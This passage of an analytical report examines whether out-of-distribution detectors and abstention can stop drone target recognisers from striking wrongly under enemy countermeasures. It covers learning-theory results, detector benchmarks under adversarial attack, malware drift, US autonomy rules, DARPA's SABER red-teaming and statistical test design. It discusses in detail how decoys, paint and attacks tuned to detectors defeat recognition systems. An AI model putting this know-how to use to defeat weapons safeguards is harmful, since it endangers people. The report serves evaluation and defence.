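The algorithm also needs a batch of inputs, while a drone in its final dive has one vehicle in view and a few seconds to decide. If an army instead ran the algorithm overnight on a day's reconnaissance video and loaded the resulting set S onto its drones, the proof would not apply, because it assumes that the learner chooses S after the enemy has chosen the inputs. Here the enemy could respond to S the next morning. A second version of the theorem covers future inputs, but only if they come from the same distribution as the batch.

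The guarantee also leaves the enemy free to cause halts. It limits rejections of ordinary inputs, while for inputs from the enemy's distribution Q, Goldwasser and colleagues can promise only

(share of Q rejected) ≤ (share of P rejected) + TV(P, Q)

If the enemy paints every truck in a pattern that never occurs in P, the total variation distance is 1 and the learner may reject all of them without breaking the guarantee.

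### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, give the learner inputs one at a time instead of in a batch. In each of T rounds, the learner receives either an ordinary input or one the enemy chose, and it never finds out which. It gives a label or abstains, then sees the true label. Its error is the number of wrong labels in all rounds plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs.

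Suppose launchers are all the vehicles longer than some unknown limit. So far the longest non-launcher was 8 metres and the shortest launcher was 10. The learner abstains between 8 and 10 metres and labels everything else, so it never mislabels a vehicle. The enemy can keep sending vehicles from inside the gap, but each true label only narrows it. The nth ordinary vehicle can fall in the gap only if it is the closest to the limit, on its side, of the n ordinary vehicles so far. Ordinary vehicles arrive in random order, so the chance of this is at most 2/n. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to fewer than 20 abstentions on ordinary vehicles, on average.

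With richer classes, a learner this cautious might abstain nearly all the time. Goel and colleagues therefore let it risk a label when a mistake would teach it a lot. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the method in November 2026. Let V be the set of rules that the learner has not yet ruled out, and let ρ_k(V) be the chance that V can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way. They measure the remaining uncertainty as

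Θ(V) = Σ β^k ρ_k(V), for k from 0 to d

where β is a number the designer picks. For each new input, the learner works out how much of Θ would remain under either label. If both labels would leave more than three quarters, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave more. If that label is wrong, the learner is left with the smaller amount, so each mistake removes at least a quarter of Θ. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and can't fall below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

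d log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

An ordinary input seldom leaves both amounts large, so the expected number of needless abstentions is at most 2T/β. With d = 2 and both β and T at 10,000, the learner makes at most 64 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions, whatever the enemy sends. With d = 1,000, the limit on mistakes is about 32,000, which guarantees nothing because there are only 10,000 rounds.

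This learner must know the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension without that knowledge, and Blanchard and colleagues tightened it. The table leaves out most constants and, for Yu and Blanchard, a logarithmic factor.

| Result | Ordinary distribution | Wrong labels | Needless abstentions |
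|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | d² log T | 6d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | d log T | 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | √(dT) | √(dT) |

Some of this gap is unavoidable. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner that doesn't know the distribution must make at least on the order of √T errors, counting both wrong labels and needless abstentions, even when d is 1. They divide the rounds into about √T blocks that all look alike. One block, picked at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the enemy supplies the rest. In each block, a label has about a 1/√T chance of being wrong, and an abstention has a similar chance of being needless, because that is the chance that the block is the ordinary one. Either choice adds about 1/√T expected errors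 per round, or about √T over the whole sequence. A hundred times as many rounds multiplies this total by ten, whereas with a known distribution it adds only about 16d to the limit on mistakes.

The table's results for an unknown distribution assume an enemy who fixes every input in advance, but an army watches what happens and responds. Yu and Blanchard left open whether every class of finite VC dimension allows a similar guarantee against an enemy who adapts. Guarantees exist for some classes, including linear rules, but the bounds are very large. For linear rules on p features, the bound from Blanchard and colleagues contains the term p⁵ log⁵ T, which is about 50 billion for ten features and a million rounds, before any constant.

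The scoring is a larger difficulty for a halt trigger. In all these results, abstaining on the enemy's inputs carries no penalty, so a learner that halts for every striped truck gets a perfect score even if all the trucks escape.

The learner also has to find out about its mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues show that it doesn't need the true label when it abstains, as long as it gets the true label whenever it makes a prediction. A halt trigger tends to produce the opposite feedback, because an operator reviews the halted cases but nobody may ever learn that a missile hit a plywood decoy.

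Other work relaxes some of the conditions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the 2023 guarantees to noisy labels, but they still don't cover an enemy that chooses the labels, as one building decoys does. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies abstention to systems that copy an expert's sequence of actions, notes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about structure or a willingness not to act in some situations.

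### Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as labelling them

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers an enemy who can change an ordinary input x by up to a distance r. A detector is robust at x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within r. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects an input and correctly labels every version within r/2.

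The classifier runs the detector on the altered input x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches within r/2 of x̂ for an input x′ that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, because x itself is close enough. The label is also correct, because

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ r/2 + r/2 = r

and the detector never gives a wrong label within r of x. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to r/2 yields a detector robust to r.

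The search would take far too long with a neural network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector. Tramèr uses it to check whether published results are plausible. If a detector withstands changes of 8 brightness steps on 90% of CIFAR-10 images, there must be a slow classifier that withstands 4 steps on 90%. The best known classifier managed about 79%. The slow classifier would need no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data seem to limit robustness more than computing time does. The published results for 12 of 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Researchers later re-examined many of these detectors and broke them completely.

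The theorem holds for any distance measure, including the area on which two paint schemes differ, so it isn't limited to faint noise. If a detector could handle any 20 square metres of new paint on a truck, a recogniser would also exist that could correctly label the truck after any 10 square metres of repainting.

Under Tramèr's definition, every rejection of an altered input counts as a success, so the definition doesn't cover an enemy who wants the attack to halt. To resist that enemy too, the system would have to accept every altered truck within r and label it correctly, which would make it a robust classifier at the full distance r, with no need to reject those inputs.

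## Whether validation on natural shift carries over to enemy action

Engineers who trust a detector because it did well in tests are relying on two premises:

1. In the shifts they tested, the detector flagged most of the recogniser's errors.
2. Future shifts will resemble the ones they tested.

If both premises are true, the detector should flag most errors in future shifts too. Engineers can check the first premise by measurement, given enough labelled images, as in the radar study. The second is a prediction about what will cause the next shift, and even a very good test score can't support it.

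### Weather, cameras and opponents

The second premise is easiest to defend for weather. Suppose engineers test the detector on 19 days picked at random from several years of weather in the region where the weapon will be used, and an attack falls on another random day from the same climate. Each of the 20 days is equally likely to be the detector's worst, so the chance that it does worse during the attack than on every test day is at most 1 in 20. This holds for any detector, as long as nobody chose the weather with the detector in mind.

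A new camera is even easier to validate for, because engineers can photograph the same trucks with both the old and new cameras before anyone uses the new one in combat.

The premise can also fail without an enemy if the tests cover the wrong conditions. In Gursoy and Mansard's results for the RegNet network, a kNN detector set to catch 95% of the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist falsely flagged 2% of ordinary images. When set to catch 95% of the images in SSB-hard, one of the near sets, it falsely flagged 71% of ordinary images. An engineer who had tested only on iNaturalist would have greatly overestimated the detector, but could have avoided this by testing on more kinds of image.

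Testing a detector under more conditions doesn't solve the problem when there is an opponent. A decoy crew keeps the designs that draw fire, which are the ones the detector doesn't flag. Over time, the crew will therefore produce shifts like those the detector missed in the test or, if it missed none, shifts the test left out.

A better score on natural shift may still delay the enemy. Suppose a detector always flags nine in ten decoy designs and never flags the tenth. An enemy that tries designs at random needs ten attempts, on average, to find one that passes. If the detector flags 99 designs in 100, the enemy needs a hundred. This assumes that the enemy's designs get past the detector about as often as natural shifts do, which favors the detector. Once the enemy has found a design that passes, it can build hundreds of copies, as in the earlier example where the flag rate fell from 95%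 to 3% in five weeks.

A detector that does well on natural shift can still miss other shifts if it relies on a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that if different images can get the same score, some shifts leave the distribution of scores unchanged, so the detector flags inputs only at its usual false alarm rate. The proof constructs such a shift by making some images more common and others with the same score less common.

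For example, suppose a recogniser gives the same range of scores to trucks seen from the side and from the front, but mislabels 2% of the side views and 40% of the front views. If 90% of trucks appear from the side and the rest from the front, it mislabels 5.8% overall. An enemy who parks every truck facing the drone raises this to 40%, and the scores look the same as before. The proof shows only that such shifts exist, not that they do harm. Weather would cause a harmful shift only by accident, but an enemy who watches which trucks survive could find one without knowing why it works.

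### The same detectors on natural and attacked images

Several studies have tested the same detectors on natural shift and on deliberately altered images. The largest, by Gursoy and Mansard in October 2026, used the OpenOOD images described earlier as its natural test. For the other test, they altered ImageNet photographs with ten standard attacks, most of which change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps, and measured how well each detector separated the altered photographs from unaltered ones.

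For each network, the table shows what happened to the detector that did best on natural shift, out of the 15 existing detectors tested. SCALE and CADRef use the network's features, while GEN uses its logits. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published scores of all 15 detectors. A value of 1 means that both tests put the detectors in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

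| Network | Best on natural shift | AUROC, natural | AUROC, attacked | Place under attack | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SCALE | 0.89 | 0.56 | 6th | −0.05 |
| RegNet | GEN | 0.93 | 0.70 | 3rd | 0.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | CADRef | 0.85 | 0.57 | 9th | 0.19 |
| Swin-T | CADRef | 0.85 | 0.63 | 5th | 0.72 |

The ranking of detectors carried over fairly well on two networks and hardly at all on the other two. Some of the agreement comes from the bottom of the list, where the detectors ASH and GradNorm took the last two places in both tests on every network except ResNet-50. Validation on natural shift was better at identifying bad detectors than at picking the best one.

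On ResNet-50, Gursoy and Mansard's TriScore came last of 16 on natural shift, with an AUROC of 0.80, but first under attack, with 0.62. Across the four networks, TriScore lost 0.17 AUROC between the natural test and the attacked one, while CADRef, ViM and kNN lost 0.26 to 0.28. Those three use the detailed layout of the training features, which Gursoy and Mansard found helps with unfamiliar objects and textures but gives no advantage under attack.

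A better detector would have helped only a little, because the highest average any detector reached under attack, on any network, was 0.72. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, TriScore flagged only 6 to 13% of the altered images, depending on the network.

These attacks also targeted only the recogniser, which made the detectors' task easier. In a separate experiment by Gursoy and Mansard, between 16% and 77% of images got a wrong label and no flag when the attack targeted only the recogniser. When the attack was also designed to lower TriScore's score, the share was between 86% and 99%.

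The order changed even more in a study that Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, first published in February. They built a detector from a Stein operator, a formula whose average is zero on data from the training distribution. In their version the score is

s(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

where f is the recogniser's output, p is the density of the training data, ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, and Δ measures curvature. A diffusion model supplies an estimate of ∇log p. On average, the score responds to a shift only to the extent that the shift moves inputs in directions that change the recogniser's output. In a test with handwritten digits, for example, moving the digits around the image changed neither the score nor the accuracy, while rotating them raised the score as accuracy fell.

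A detector like this should be less likely to flag harmless changes the way the radar detector flagged clean images. However, Kozyra and Reinert found that estimating the curvature term for ImageNet took too much computation, so they used only the rest of the formula. In an extended version, they also combined the strongest responses across classes.

The natural images in their ImageNet test showed house numbers, textures and scenes. The attacked images came from three standard attacks on a ResNet-50.

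| Detector | AUROC, natural | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| kNN | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Energy | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| TASTE, extended version | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| SCOPED, based on a diffusion model | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Across the ten existing detectors in the study, the rank correlation between performance on natural images and performance under attack was about zero. ViM came first on natural images but was far below chance under attack, while SCOPED was below chance on natural images and came first under attack. Energy's score of 0.22 under attack means that it usually rated the attacked images as more ordinary than the unaltered ones, probably because the attacks made the logits larger.

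The Mahalanobis method did fairly well in both tests, but these attacks were not aimed at it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reduced its AUROC to zero with attacks that were.

The two studies also report different results for individual detectors. PRO, which searches for small changes to an image that lower its score, scored 0.60 under attack on Gursoy and Mansard's ResNet-50, the best of the 15 existing detectors. It scored only 0.27 in Kozyra and Reinert's test on the same network design, and 0.36 on natural images. Results depend so much on the attacks and settings that a single score under attack is also a weak guide.

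*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from October 2025, tested detectors on CIFAR-10 photographs altered by a simple one-step attack. On energy, Mahalanobis and another feature score, the attacked photographs and photographs flipped left to right scored close to ordinary ones, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored much higher. The study's main AUROC figure averages results on these four sets and a fifth set of partly blacked-out photographs. Mahalanobis averaged 0.84. A detector could reach that average with 0.92 on each of the other four sets and only 0.52 on the attacked photographs, so a single average is a poor basis for ranking detectors against an enemy.

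### What malware shows about real opponents

The attackers in these experiments were researchers running standard software. Malware, by contrast, comes from people who gain when a detector fails. Malware collections are dated, so researchers can train a detector on one year's samples and test it on the next year's. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that attackers modify malware partly to change what it does and partly to avoid detection.

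Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) give the most detailed test of whether strangeness scores find errors in such data, in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They used about 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, with roughly nine harmless apps for each malicious one. They trained ten classifiers on the 2021 apps and tested them on the rest month by month. Each month they updated each classifier with the correct labels of 400 apps, chosen mainly for the classifier's low confidence or a high strangeness score.

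Even with these updates, every classifier got worse over the 30 months that Herzog and colleagues reported. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of malware found with the share of malware alarms that are right, fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month. The best classifier's F1 averaged only 43.5%.

They also tested 16 ways of scoring apps by uncertainty or strangeness. An analyst who reviewed the 400 highest-scoring apps each month would have seen between 17% and 31% of the month's errors, depending on the score. Reviewing 400 random apps would have caught about 12%, so the scores helped, but the analyst would still have missed at least two thirds of the errors.

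The next table gives the AUROC of four scores at telling misclassified apps from correctly classified ones in the same month.

| Classifier and score | First six months | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, softmax confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| HCC, softmax confidence | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with similar training apps | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CADE, distance from class averages | 0.56 | 0.51 |

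The two scores designed to find drifted apps performed at about chance, while plain softmax confidence did better. CADE's score resembles Mahalanobis distance, and its errors were concentrated among the apps that looked most typical. Of the 1% of apps closest to a class average, 17% had the wrong label, about twice the rate for apps picked at random. Malware that resembles ordinary software survives longest, and this selection could produce the pattern, but Herzog and colleagues did not test the cause.

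Holding back the uncertain apps didn't reliably help either. For nine of the 16 scores, it lowered F1 on the remaining apps because it removed correct malware alarms faster than errors. F1 rose by 6 to 7 points with four versions of Transcendent, a method that compares each app with labelled examples of its predicted class.

The results depend heavily on the data. On two older collections, F1 stayed level or rose. In one test on the AndroZoo collection, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its score for detecting its own errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46. An army that monitored only its recogniser's accuracy would miss a similar failure in its OOD detector.

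Other studies also find that performance drops over time or on data from a new source. *McNdroid* (2026) trained models on Android apps from 2013 and found that F1 fell sharply on apps from 2016 and later. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), a detector with a fixed threshold kept working for nine months on one collection, possibly helped by a language model whose training data included the samples or reports about them. At the same threshold, it missed about half the malware from another source and period.

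The most favourable evidence concerns whole batches of samples. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared malware classifiers that were never retrained, retrained at regular intervals, or retrained only when the data appeared to have changed. One of their methods for detecting change learns a boundary around most of the earlier samples, then checks whether the ratio of outliers to inliers changes in later ones. Across 20 combinations of malware families and four kinds of classifier, retraining when this method signalled a change was far more accurate than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than regular retraining and needed fewer new models.

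An army could use a similar check to decide when its recogniser needs new training images. The check can't identify which of today's trucks has the wrong label, so it doesn't replace a halt trigger.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Some differences suggest that the problem is smaller for armies than the malware results imply. Malware authors can often test a new file on a commercial scanner before releasing it, and they can copy it effortlessly. Truck crews seldom have the enemy's recogniser to test their paint on. The decline that Herzog and colleagues measured also includes the effect of changes in harmless apps, which get frequent updates, whereas civilian trucks change much more slowly.

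Other differences suggest that the malware results understate the problem. The people who wrote the malware in these collections were trying to get past commercial products, not the research classifiers in the studies, so the OOD scores faced real opponents who weren't targeting them. Herzog and colleagues also had immediate access to the correct label for every app they chose for updating the classifier, whereas an army may never get some labels. Even for malware, *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that true labels usually arrive after a significant delay, which limits methods that monitor the error rate.

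Decoys have no close counterpart in these tests. Most malware has to look harmless, like an army truck disguised as a civilian one, whereas a decoy has to look like a target. The malware results are therefore more relevant to disguised vehicles than to plywood launchers. They make it hard to argue that a detector's early performance will last against real opponents, but the exact rates of decline shouldn't be applied to weapons.

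### What natural validation is good for

Bad weather and broken sensors don't stop when a war starts. If a cracked lens or heavy rain makes a recogniser label an ambulance as a truck, a halt can save lives whatever the enemy is doing. The share of all errors that a detector flags is

D = wD_n + (1 − w)D_e

where w is the share of errors with natural causes, and D_n and D_e are the shares it flags among natural errors and among those the enemy causes. Suppose 40 of 100 errors have natural causes, and the detector flags 90% of those but only 10% of the enemy's. It flags 42 errors in total. That is much worse than the 90% from validation, but an army without the detector would have caught none of them this way.

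Measuring false alarms also requires natural images. A detector might flag 30% of correctly labelled trucks on rainy days, and no test on attacked images would reveal this.

Natural tests can also eliminate poor detectors before anyone runs an attack. In Gursoy and Mansard's natural test, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.42 on Swin-T and 0.41 on ViT-B/16, which is worse than guessing, so an engineer could reject it for those networks. *CURE-OOD* (2026) found similar failures in medical models that predict survival. When images were acquired in a different way, some OOD scores were more ordinary for the changed images than for the familiar ones. Those scores are based on the assumption that larger outputs mean a more familiar input, but in these models the unfamiliar images tended to produce the larger outputs.

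SCOPED did worse than guessing on natural images and best under attack, which shows that a detector with a low score on natural shift can still be useful against an enemy. But a halt trigger has to work in both situations, so SCOPED could at most serve as a second detector alongside one that handles natural shift.

Natural validation may also be informative about crude or hurried countermeasures. A crew that paints a truck overnight with whatever is in the depot has no chance to find out which patterns go unflagged, so the result may look much like any other unfamiliar surface. Detectors often do well on unfamiliar surfaces. ViM, for example, scored 0.98 on photographs of textures with Gursoy and Mansard's ResNet-50, but only 0.66 on SSB-hard. A striped truck is harder than a picture of pure texture because it keeps a truck's outline. Engineers could use civilian vans and buses with large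 advertisements as a closer natural test, since these are also vehicles in unusual patterns.

This benefit lasts until the enemy learns from the results. The table shows how much an engineer can infer from a good score on natural shift about performance against each kind of countermeasure. The first row covers ordinary faults and weather for comparison.

| Cause of the shift | What a good natural-shift score tells | Reason |
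|---|---|---|
| Weather, a new camera or a sensor fault | A lot, if the tests covered it | Nobody chose it for its effect on the detector |
| Jammed video, with the recogniser on the ground | Something about flags, nothing about whether anyone can answer them | Broken pictures resemble ordinary transmission faults |
| Improvised paint, tyres or tarpaulins, when first used | Something, if the recogniser draws a box | The crew doesn't yet know what works |
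| Paint that crews kept because their trucks survived | Little | The crews selected it by results |
| Nets and branches | Little | The detector can't score a vehicle without a box |
| Thermal covers | Little, unless the tests used thermal images with similar cold patches | Contrast depends on the cover, the sky and the time of day |
| Crude decoys | Something at first | Crews will drop designs that draw no fire |
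| Convincing decoys | Almost nothing | Their images match those of real targets |
| Army trucks disguised as civilian ones | Almost nothing | They resemble ordinary civilian trucks |
| Patterns computed from a copy of the recogniser | Almost nothing | Detectors' scores fall under attack, and their ranking can change |
| Paint meant to cause halts | Only how often halts occur without an enemy | The enemy decides how many trucks to paint |
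| False position signals | Nothing | The images are genuine |

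## Testing a halt trigger against an adapting opponent

Short of a war, the most relevant evidence about enemy action comes from a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. The team has to see the results of its attempts and try again, because a real enemy will. US rules for autonomous weapons require some of this testing but don't specify the details.

### What US rules require

In 2023, the Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09 to require testing weapons against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The corresponding passage in the 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not countermeasures. The 2012 version also said that testing would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no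 finite number of tests could ensure that weapons will function as anticipated.

In its directive, the Department of Defense lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. It adds that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets, so a halt trigger that stopped every attack would not satisfy the directive.

The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data, and the service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. An autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if the expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those it was approved for, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive doesn't define a substantial difference or set a numerical threshold for sufficient confidence. Semi-autonomous weapons, which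 attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review. A drone that dives on a truck its operator picked would therefore be exempt, but the testing rules would still cover it.

The directive may already have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies in this area, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had announced an update before the memorandum.

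NSPM-11 addresses enemy countermeasures less than the directive does. It requires AI systems to be robust, meaning that they maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". An engineer could try to demonstrate robustness by testing only with fog and new cameras. Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Read literally, this would cover an enemy who uses paint to fool the system, and no test could prove compliance. But the clause suggests contract terms as one way to comply, so it is probably aimed mainly at suppliers and hackers. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days. Those methods could matter more than its general language, but officials may classify them.

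Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel had approved some by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

In a letter about the planned update, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident on purpose, because the United States could lose access to bases or airspace as a result. A test should include an enemy with this aim, who would want the weapon to hit the wrong people.

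### GARD and SABER

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began around 2020, developed defences against deceptive inputs and a software testbed for comparing them. Its successor in this field, SABER, pits a red team against complete ground vehicles and drones. It does this because, according to DARPA's *SABER* page, much research has dealt with natural shift but nobody has practically demonstrated deliberate attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown.

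The plan comes from Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective contractors by the programme's manager. The red team first tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, then to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. It can combine physical objects, attacks on the AI model, hacking and electronic warfare. Each of the two series lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team's score is

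R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

where P is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both put on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one.

Suppose the weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, while T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. The score is 2.5. If the team later produces the same attack in a quarter of the time, T falls to 0.1 and the score rises by a third, to 3.3, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Rewarding faster production suits a contest in which each side's advantage lasts only weeks. Bastian set a target of scoring 40% above the first experiment by the fourth experiment.

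DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives some of the rules for the red team, which learns from each assessment and works with four levels of access to the system. The team must consider several sensors at once, and its effectiveness depends partly on whether it degrades a human supervisor's decisions. It will share its findings with the system's developers, but the programme does not include making the system more robust.

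SABER therefore includes an opponent who learns and uses up resources with each attempt, which the OOD benchmarks lack. But its main measures wouldn't show whether a halt trigger works, because the failure rate for a strike mission doesn't distinguish between a drone that misses the truck, one that attacks a decoy and one that stops for a flag nobody answers. Bastian's slides show a decoy and camouflage in front of an infrared target recogniser, but only as a notional illustration.

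No SABER results appear to be public. On 4 May 2026, the US software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests, so the work will probably continue for some time. The results may also stay secret, since participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication.

The cardboard-box trial is still the closest thing to a published military test of this kind, although it didn't include a halt trigger. All eight Marines got through. If their attempts had been independent, this would show with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed at least 69% of the time. However, two of the Marines shared a box and two others somersaulted, so the trial tested about three ideas.

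### Designing the test

Engineers first sort countermeasures into families, such as nets, paint, thermal covers, civilian disguises, decoys and jamming, and keep whole families out of development. They can't use a withheld family to train the recogniser, choose the OOD score or set its threshold. A test on a random split of the photographs would be much easier to pass. If 1,000 pictures show trucks under the same dozen nets, every net in a random fifth of the pictures will probably also appear in the rest. With six families, the engineers can build the system six times, leaving out a different family each time. Independent testers should also keep at least one family that the engineers don't know about.

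The red team then gets a fixed budget, perhaps $200,000, thirty days and 200 drone passes. It sees which vehicles the drone attacked, turned away from or ignored, which is roughly what an enemy would see. A second team could start with a captured drone's software. Each team may change its designs after every day of flying. It should pursue everything an enemy might want, including trucks that survive, decoys that draw fire, large numbers of halts, and the kind of incident Gallego fears.

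The testers should report how the failure rate changes as the red team spends its budget. A system that fails 15% of the time on the first day and 20% on the thirtieth is probably a better choice for a long war than one that rises from 5% to 60% over the same period.

Testers also have to measure the red team's best design again in fresh trials, because its top score is partly luck. Suppose the team tries 20 designs ten times each, and every design has a true 10% chance of getting past the system on each try. There is a 77% chance that at least one design will succeed in 30% or more of its trials.

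During the trials, the testers log every vehicle on the range, for example with GPS trackers, so they can count the ones that never get a box. The table shows invented results for 100 passes over army trucks with each of four countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | No box | Wrong label, no flag | Flag | Right label, no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and branches | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Striped paint | 10 | 2 | 60 | 28 |
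| Thermal covers | 30 | 3 | 22 | 45 |
| Civilian disguise | 5 | 70 | 10 | 15 |

Unflagged errors average 20%, but the rate for disguised trucks is 70%, and an enemy who notices will disguise every truck. Nets cause few unflagged errors, yet almost half the netted trucks get away because the recogniser misses them. Striped paint seems nearly harmless if the testers don't count the 60 halts. Decoys need a separate table because ignoring them is correct. Civilian vehicles also need one because the worst result for them is an attack that nobody stops.

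Testers should run some passes with the radio link jammed, and with an operator who is also watching several other drones. A flag then counts as a success only if someone makes the right decision in time or the drone's default action is correct.

The testers have to repeat all this after each retraining. They can replay recorded video through the new model with little effort, which shows whether old weaknesses have come back. But the red team tuned its old designs to the old model, so the new model will tend to do better against them than against designs the team had spent a few days tuning to it. Each retraining therefore needs at least a short new round of attacks.

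### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose a system goes through 300 independent trials without an unflagged failure, meaning a wrong label that the detector lets pass. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 4.9%. A higher rate would make that result less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need 473 trials with no more than one failure to get back to 1%.

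The trials have to be independent. If the 300 are video frames from ten passes over the same truck, they may count as little more than ten trials, and the limit is then about 26%. The testers also have to count misses separately, because a recogniser that drew no boxes at all would complete the 300 trials without an unflagged wrong label.

Splitting the trials among families weakens the result for each one. With six families and 50 trials each, the average failure rate is still below about 1%, but the upper limit on the rate for any single family is 5.8%. To show that every family is below 1%, the testers need about 300 clean trials per family, or 1,800 in all.

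The 1% applies only to the mix of encounters in the test. Suppose one encounter in a thousand involves a convincing decoy, which causes an unflagged failure 80% of the time, and the other encounters fail 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.18%, and the system has a 58% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the enemy then builds enough decoys to make up half of all encounters, the failure rate rises to 40%, even though the system hasn't changed and the test result was correct.

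Testing each family separately protects against this kind of change. If every family is below 1%, the enemy gains nothing by using more of one and less of another. It can still gain by inventing a new family or finding an unusually good design within an old one.

### When a validation should expire

A new method doesn't make the old figure useless at once. If a share s of encounters involves the new method and the rest are as before, the failure rate is at most

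(1 − s)p + s

because in the worst case every encounter with the new method is a failure. With p at 1% and s at 5%, the limit is about 6%. An army that can accept 5% would have to treat its validation as expired once new methods make up about 4% of encounters. If the enemy changes over completely, s is 1 and the limit is 100%, so the 300 trials no longer say anything.

If a new method appeared in 4% of encounters, analysts would need to review about 74 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would also have to recognise it, which is easy with stripes but may be impossible with a good decoy.

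An expiry date on the test result guards against changes that nobody notices. Suppose new methods appear at random, once every six weeks on average, which fits estimates of how fast each side in Ukraine adapts. The chance that none has appeared t weeks after the test is then e^(−t/6).

| Time since the test | 4 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no new method has appeared | 91% | 72% | 51% | 26% |

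An army that wanted to be 90% sure would have to let the validation expire after about four and a half days, but a single SABER exercise takes at least seven days. A realistic limit would therefore be longer and less safe, perhaps four weeks. The validation would expire sooner if engineers retrained the model, the enemy captured a drone with the same software, or analysts confirmed a new countermeasure.

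After expiry, commanders could keep using the drones if they required an operator to approve each attack just before impact, or limited the weapon to places with no civilian traffic, until the testers have run new trials. They could also accept the risk, knowing that the 1% figure no longer applied.

An enemy could exploit this rule too. If any new pattern ends a validation, the enemy can take a weapon out of normal use for weeks by repainting a few trucks. A limit based on how many encounters involve the new method is harder to exploit, because the enemy has to repaint many trucks to reach it.

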